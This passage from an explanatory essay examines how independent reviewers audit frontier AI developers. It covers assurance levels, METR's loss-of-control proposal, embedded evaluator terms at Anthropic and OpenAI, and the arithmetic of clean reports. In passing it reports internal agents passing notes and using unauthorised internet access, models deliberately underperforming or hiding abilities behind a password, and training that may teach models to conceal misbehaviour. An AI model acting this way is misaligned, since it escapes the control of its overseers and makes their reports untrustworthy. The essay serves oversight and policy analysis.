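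Under this scheme, every conclusion lists the conditions it depends on, such as a model version and a set of safeguards, and lapses when one of them changes materially. Readers would then know when a favourable report no longer applies. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody agrees on how large a change should trigger a new review. A developer could also make many small changes, none of which counts as material. And people sometimes don't recognise that they are changing how a model is used, as when Anthropic gave vendors' workers access to its models through a platform that the company's risk analysis later overlooked.

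### Getting evidence the developer hasn't selected

Reviewers should draw their own random sample of records, for the reasons given in the earlier calculation, and check that the list they draw from is complete. They can compare it with a count kept for another purpose, such as billing. If the billing system shows ten million conversations on a platform and the safety log shows six million, reviewers need an explanation for the missing four million.

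Reviewers should choose interviewees from a full staff list that includes contractors and on-call engineers. They can interview many more people than they need, so that managers can't easily work out who raised a concern. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest level of assurance, rewards for people who disclose hidden computing power or theft. None of this helps if staff don't know about the problem, as with the open internet connection at Irregular. Staff who know may still keep quiet if they own shares in the company or fear for their jobs.

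Evidence from sources the developer doesn't own is harder for it to shape. A cloud provider knows how much computing power a customer rented, a contractor has its own logs, and the victim of an attack has records of the attack. Brundage and colleagues particularly emphasise compute accounting, which tracks how a company used its computing power. If a developer reports three large training runs but used enough computing power for five, it may have a model that nobody has shown the reviewers. This would help with the problem METR faced in November, when it depended on Anthropic for the list of models. But the method is technically difficult, auditors at the lower levels of assurance would still have to take the figures largely on trust, and a developer with its own data centres would own most of the evidence.

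Reviewers also need the right to state what the host withheld. METR used this right in November. In October, Anthropic had announced broader terms for a team of six METR researchers. According to Infobae, they received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

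Anthropic can't veto what the six publish and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to Scripps News, McCandlish said that the November assessment had begun well before this arrangement and was separate from it, so its heavy redactions aren't evidence of how the new terms work.

The new terms still exclude customer data, legally privileged communications, and details of the models' architecture. Each exclusion has an ordinary justification but could hide something relevant. Without customer data, reviewers may not see how people misuse a model. If lawyers lead the investigation of an incident, legal privilege could cover the findings.

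Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor assumes that the withheld information is unfavorable. A developer that wouldn't say how many attempts its model had at the hacking tasks would get no credit for the score of 12. The rule gives an honest company a reason to answer, but it only works for documents the auditor knows to ask for.

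### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of a review need to know how much it could have found. In their January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which combine many of these features into progressively deeper reviews.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could detect | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model through an API, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; deliberate concealment |
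| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
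| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

At Level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, so they might notice that a developer has underestimated one, but only if ordinary methods reveal it. Their conclusion would cover one system at one point in time. In the paper's example, auditors test a system through an API for three weeks and see no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

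Level 2 does the most to correct wrong assumptions about capability. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and check that the company released the same model they examined. But repeating tests isn't enough. In the hacking case, auditors who ran the same 100 tasks with one attempt and no tools would get 12 again and confirm the mistake. They would find the 60 only through the other part of Level 2, attacking the system in ways the standard tests don't cover.

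Levels 3 and 4 mainly address the host's control over the review. At Level 3, auditors can examine any system, process or decision, and they watch major training runs and releases as they happen. Level 4 adds checks built into the computing hardware, and Brundage and colleagues compare its rigour to that of arms control treaty verification. Level 4 audit teams would share no dependencies, which would also reduce shared blind spots.

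None of the levels offers much assurance about hazards that nobody has recognised. Even at Level 3, the paper lists unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the remaining uncertainties. Broader access gives auditors more chances to find something strange, but it isn't enough for them to understand what they find.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems generally, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected Level 2 to become practical in the first half of 2026. If large investments began soon, they tentatively expected Level 3 to follow in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027.

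METR's reviews don't fit neatly into these levels. The November assessment had the length, interviews and computing records of Level 2, but METR didn't run the unreleased models, and auditors would run such models even at Level 1. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's written report, so it falls below Level 1. Differences like these could be lost in a single number, so reviewers should also list which features their review had.

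### METR's proposal for loss-of-control risk

In October 2026 METR published *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It sets out the questions about developers' internal use of AI on which the public needs more evidence, and a way for developers to produce and share that evidence with METR. It has three parts:

- **Alignment:** reviewers analyse the developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment.
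- **Control:** reviewers analyse whether AI agents inside the company could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **Acceleration of research:** reviewers analyse how much AI automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

The part on acceleration tests an assumption about capability. METR's November work at Anthropic shows that reviewers can do this, though with a wide margin of error. The control analysis is a stress test in which reviewers examine what would happen if the agents were hostile. They don't first have to settle whether the agents are hostile, so the test gives some protection even when the alignment analysis is wrong.

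The alignment part comes closest to a search for unrecognised hazards because it starts from what models have done. At OpenAI, an analysis of incidents in June 2026 might have connected the notes that agents left each other with their unauthorised internet access. The question about training matters because a developer that punishes bad behaviour whenever it sees it may teach a model to hide it. An improving record could then mean that the model has become safer or only that it has become better at hiding bad behaviour. But the analysis can only include incidents that someone noticed and recorded.

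METR's proposal addresses host control by asking developers to share evidence, so it still depends on their cooperation. It also covers only loss of control. The gap in Anthropic's biological filters concerned misuse by people, so reviewers could have followed the proposal perfectly without examining that gap.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the research organisation GovAI, recommends starting with a partly different set of subjects: the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security controls, and the alignment of models. It also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. That route could matter more than the reports, because in July 2026 less than a week passed between OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests and the break-in at Hugging Face. An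 evaluator who saw the danger would have needed to reach someone with the power to stop the tests that day. Apollo Research likewise warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

### How much a clean report is worth

A clean report, meaning one in which reviewers found no serious hazard, should reassure people only as far as the review could have found one. The effect can be calculated from two numbers, if reviewers never report a hazard that isn't there:

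P(hazard | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

In this formula, p is the chance, before the review, that a serious hazard exists. The detection rate d is the chance that the review finds the hazard if it exists. The numerator is the chance that the hazard exists and the reviewers miss it. The denominator is the chance of a clean report, whether or not the hazard exists.

If 100 of 1,000 developers have a serious hazard, p = 0.1. A weak review that detects 5 per cent of hazards finds 5 and misses 95. The other 900 developers also get clean reports, which makes 995 in all. A developer with a clean report therefore still has a 95 in 995 chance of a serious hazard, or 9.5 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for better reviews.

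| Detection rate | Hazards missed | Clean reports | Chance of a hazard after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 995 | 9.5% |
| 60% | 40 | 940 | 4.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |

The weak review lowers the chance by only half a percentage point, even if its report looks thorough. A review would have to find slightly more than half of the hazards to halve the chance.

The same review can also have very different detection rates for different hazards. A process audit might find 60 per cent of broken safeguards but only 5 per cent of mistaken assumptions about a model's capabilities. A clean report should then raise confidence in the safeguards but add very little confidence in those assumptions. An OSART mission that never examined the design basis had almost no chance of detecting that a flood could exceed the assumed height, so a good report should have left people about as worried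 about floods as before.

Nobody knows the real detection rates for AI reviews. Calculating them would require counting the hazards that reviewers missed as well as those they found, and people usually discover a missed hazard only if it causes an incident. Reviews have also been few and have differed in subject and terms of access, so a success in one is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

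Planted test problems could give a rough estimate of how much a review misses. Before the review, an independent group would place known faults in the material and keep a sealed list of them. It might switch off the filter on a platform with no real users, alter a transcript, or add a model trained to hide an ability unless the tester types a password. Airport security services similarly send testers with dummy weapons through their own checkpoints.

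If the reviewers found 12 of 20 planted faults, the estimated detection rate would be 60 per cent. With so few faults, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 36 to 81 per cent. In the example above, a clean report would leave a chance of roughly 2 to 7 per cent that the hazard was present. Several reviews with planted faults would narrow the range.

The method has two serious weaknesses. Reviewers who know that someone has planted faults may search harder than usual. And people can only plant faults they have imagined, so the test measures almost nothing about how well reviewers find hazards that no one has recognised. A good score could therefore overstate how well reviewers do on real hazards. A poor score would be more informative, because reviewers who miss faults designed to be found will probably miss harder ones too.

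## Who could carry out such reviews, and what stands in the way?

How much a review detects depends heavily on who does it. The table compares five kinds of reviewer. "Power to insist" means the ability to get answers or changes from a reluctant host.

| Reviewer | Expertise in AI models | Independence | Access to secrets | Power to insist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of rival developers | Highest | Weak, because they compete with the host | Hardest to get | None, unless an industry body makes reviews compulsory |
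| Non-profit evaluators | High, but few people | Good on money, weaker on access | Growing, by contract | Can criticise in public or walk away |
| Government institutes | High in a few countries | Good, but open to political pressure | Possible, with legal protection | Strong if a law provides it |
| Commercial auditors | Stronger on process than on models | Weak while the host pays | By contract | Can refuse to sign a favourable report |
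| Mixed teams | Broadest | Depends on who picks and pays them | More people to trust with secrets | As strong as the strongest member's |

### Rivals as reviewers

Safety staff from another developer would come closest to a WANO team. They work on getting models to show their full ability, so in the invented hacking case they would probably ask on the first morning about the single attempt. They would be less help in finding hazards that the whole industry has overlooked.

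The main obstacle is secrecy. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, says Anthropic and OpenAI feared that outside evaluators could carry proprietary information to competitors. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Companies with those worries are unlikely to let in a competitor's engineers.

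Competition law is another obstacle. Competitors generally may not coordinate prices, output or release dates, and exchanging plans can count as evidence that they did. A review of an unreleased model would show a rival what the model can do and roughly when it will go on sale. If the rival's reviewers then advised a delay, their employer would benefit. Many nuclear operators sell electricity in separate regions, so they have less to gain from each other's delays.

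Lawyers could reduce the risk by fixing the subjects of the reviews in advance, or by having an independent body collect the findings and pass on only the safety lessons. But a scheme run by the largest developers would still attract suspicion. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". He was talking about regulation, but expensive industry standards could shut out small companies in the same way.

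The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 avoided most of these problems because each company tested models that the other had already released. That also made it less useful for finding hazards early.

### Non-profits, governments and commercial auditors

Non-profit evaluators have produced the most detailed public reviews so far. METR does this work unpaid and has rules to stop leaks. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most METR staff. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team embedded there learns, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This separation makes it hard for the embedded team to compare Anthropic's practices with those that colleagues have seen elsewhere.

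Some critics still doubt METR's independence. Clubic reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others point to Anthropic's ties with the AI safety movement, which METR also came from. These ties could give METR and Anthropic the same blind spots, though they don't make METR's findings wrong, and METR has criticised Anthropic's public reporting.

Only governments can force a developer to cooperate. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. The British and American AI institutes have mostly worked by agreement with developers.

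Other public bodies have stronger powers but tend to use them after something has gone wrong. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel documents and testimony from executives in its investigation of AI companies. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

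Commercial auditors have more staff and long experience of keeping clients' secrets. The consulting firm Accenture bought the AI specialist Faculty in 2026, and Faculty now leads Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic. But Anthropic pays for the work, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to want customers to trust the technology.

A mixed team seems best in principle. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some expertise bring in subcontractors or form a consortium. A non-profit could run the models while a commercial auditor traced the records and an accident investigator followed up anything odd. A government official could demand what the host refused to hand over. The joint team from METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI was a small step in this direction, though both organisations specialise in AI safety.

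### What the developers promised and what they have delivered

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised more than any developer had delivered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators; Altman says OpenAI will do the same |
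| 18 September | Anthropic announces its partnership with Accenture |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord, which includes outside auditors |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-like access for METR |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces pilot assessments by four organisations |
| 3 December | The White House announces deadlines for the accord |

Anthropic and OpenAI offered less in negotiations than they had pledged. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, and one said that Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

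A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's new access. Most evaluators won't start with the same terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
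- Those in the third, so far only METR, have similar publishing rights and employee-like access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, which disclosed the eleven-month gap in the biological filters. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, although Anthropic had recently found its own assumptions on this subject wrong. Anthropic says it would consider wider rights once SecureBio has finished.

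OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a research company that analyses what happens inside them. Zvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour | Covers one training run |
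| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Can't freely publish what employees say |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access in its six-week pilot is far from employee-level. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't be able to set different terms for each assessor.

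The restriction on conversations could matter most. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story, reports that Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. None of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. Under these rules, an engineer who had seen the agents' message board in May 2026 could have told an assessor about it privately only if OpenAI had already approved that engineer.

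OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, and according to Zvi, the official reason for firing them was that they had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they may make other employees hesitate to speak to an assessor.

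The pilots have strengths. Transluce's complete findings go to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI turned down. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will spend four months examining training, testing and internal use. Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions.

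But the programme leaves two gaps. As Zvi points out, no assessor will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the main work of a process audit. The second gap is that none of the four subjects is mainly about whether OpenAI has underestimated what its models can do. They concern what the models tend to do and whether safeguards would catch it, so all the pilots could go well without revealing a mistaken assumption about capabilities.

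### What the accord and the audit laws require

The White House accord calls for something closer to a process audit. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document with four layers of control. The companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board reviews the results.

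An auditor with that brief could have caught the gap in Anthropic's biological filters by testing whether they were running on every platform. The same auditor could have approved the controls in the hacking case, because they worked as designed. The accord also has no enforcement mechanism.

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors could therefore start work before the companies have decided what counts as an adequate control. The White House described the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which might include testing the models themselves. OpenAI has already said its four assessments support its commitments under the accord.

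Laws could strengthen auditors' position, but their requirements differ. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for tests of the model. Signatories should have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions for models similar to those already shown to be safe and for developers that have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce.

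Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. How much these audits could catch depends on what the auditor is required to do. The company in the hacking case would pass a pure compliance audit every year, but it could fail if the law also required the auditor to judge whether the tests were strong enough.

Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, proposed other approaches. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and decide much of what to examine. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Registration can help remove auditors who are incompetent or have conflicts of interest, but it doesn't give any auditor access to a developer.

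### Too few reviewers, and the question of who pays

Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and says large banks get whole teams of examiners. He still calls the arrangement a real step forward.

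Even teams of that size would be hard to staff across developers. One team of six for each of the accord's six signatories would take 36 people, and a second, independent team at each would bring the total to 72. If developers insist that nobody work inside two companies at once, the teams can't share members. The developers also compete to hire people with these skills. AI tools could do some of the reading, but the ones METR used in the Hugging Face investigation were often unreliable.

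Money may increase the supply of reviewers. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That is about $200 million a year each, enough to train many people, though gaining experience takes longer. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Accenture will also work with other developers, which should help its staff gain experience faster.

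Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it is paying Accenture. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor has a contract worth $20 million a year, and a critical report would cut the chance of renewal from 90 to 50 per cent. The report would then cost the auditor an expected $8 million (0.4 × $20 million). An unpaid evaluator would lose no fee but could still lose its access.

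So who chooses the reviewer matters at least as much as who pays. If developers paid into a common fund and an independent body assigned the reviewers, reviewers would no longer risk losing their next job by writing a harsh report. Until then, standard terms would at least make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient reviewer. Brundage and colleagues recommend such terms, along with accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms. This overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work, which would give auditors a reason to be strict even with paying clients.

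### Could a weak review be worse than none?

Some critics fear that a weak review does more harm than good, because it may find little but still reassure customers, investors, lawmakers and perhaps the developer's own staff. Krell has seen security audits in which two people found real problems in the areas they had time to reach, while the rest was "sampling error dressed up as assurance". A government that prefers self-policing can also point to voluntary reviews as a reason not to pass a law.

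A little complacency could cancel the benefit of a review that detects few hazards. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 developers have a serious hazard, and the other 900 all get clean reports. If developers fix everything the reviewers find, a review that detects 5 per cent of hazards removes 5. That benefit is cancelled if only 5 of the 900, or one in 180, relax their precautions because of a clean report and create a new hazard. A review that detects 60 per cent of hazards removes 60, so one in 15 of the 900 would have to do the same to cancel its benefit.

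Defenders of imperfect reviews reply that without them the public has only the developer's word. Anthropic's record supports them. Outsiders learned from METR's reviews that the February report was poorly argued and that the August report understated the acceleration. Anthropic might eventually have disclosed both problems itself, but nobody could have counted on that.

This reply works when the alternative is no review at all, but less well against people who want compulsory audits and believe that voluntary ones will delay them. Nobody can yet tell whether they will. The accord could reduce the pressure on lawmakers to act, or lawmakers could learn from a year of narrow pilots which powers an auditor needs.

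The danger also depends on what reviewers are allowed to say about the limits of their reviews. A reader who learns that Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models knows not to draw conclusions about them. But a developer can advertise that independent experts examined its models without mentioning the limits, so contracts should require any developer that cites a review to state its scope. If the terms forbid an evaluator to reveal what the developer withheld, the evaluator would do better to decline, because readers couldn't tell a narrow review from a thorough one.
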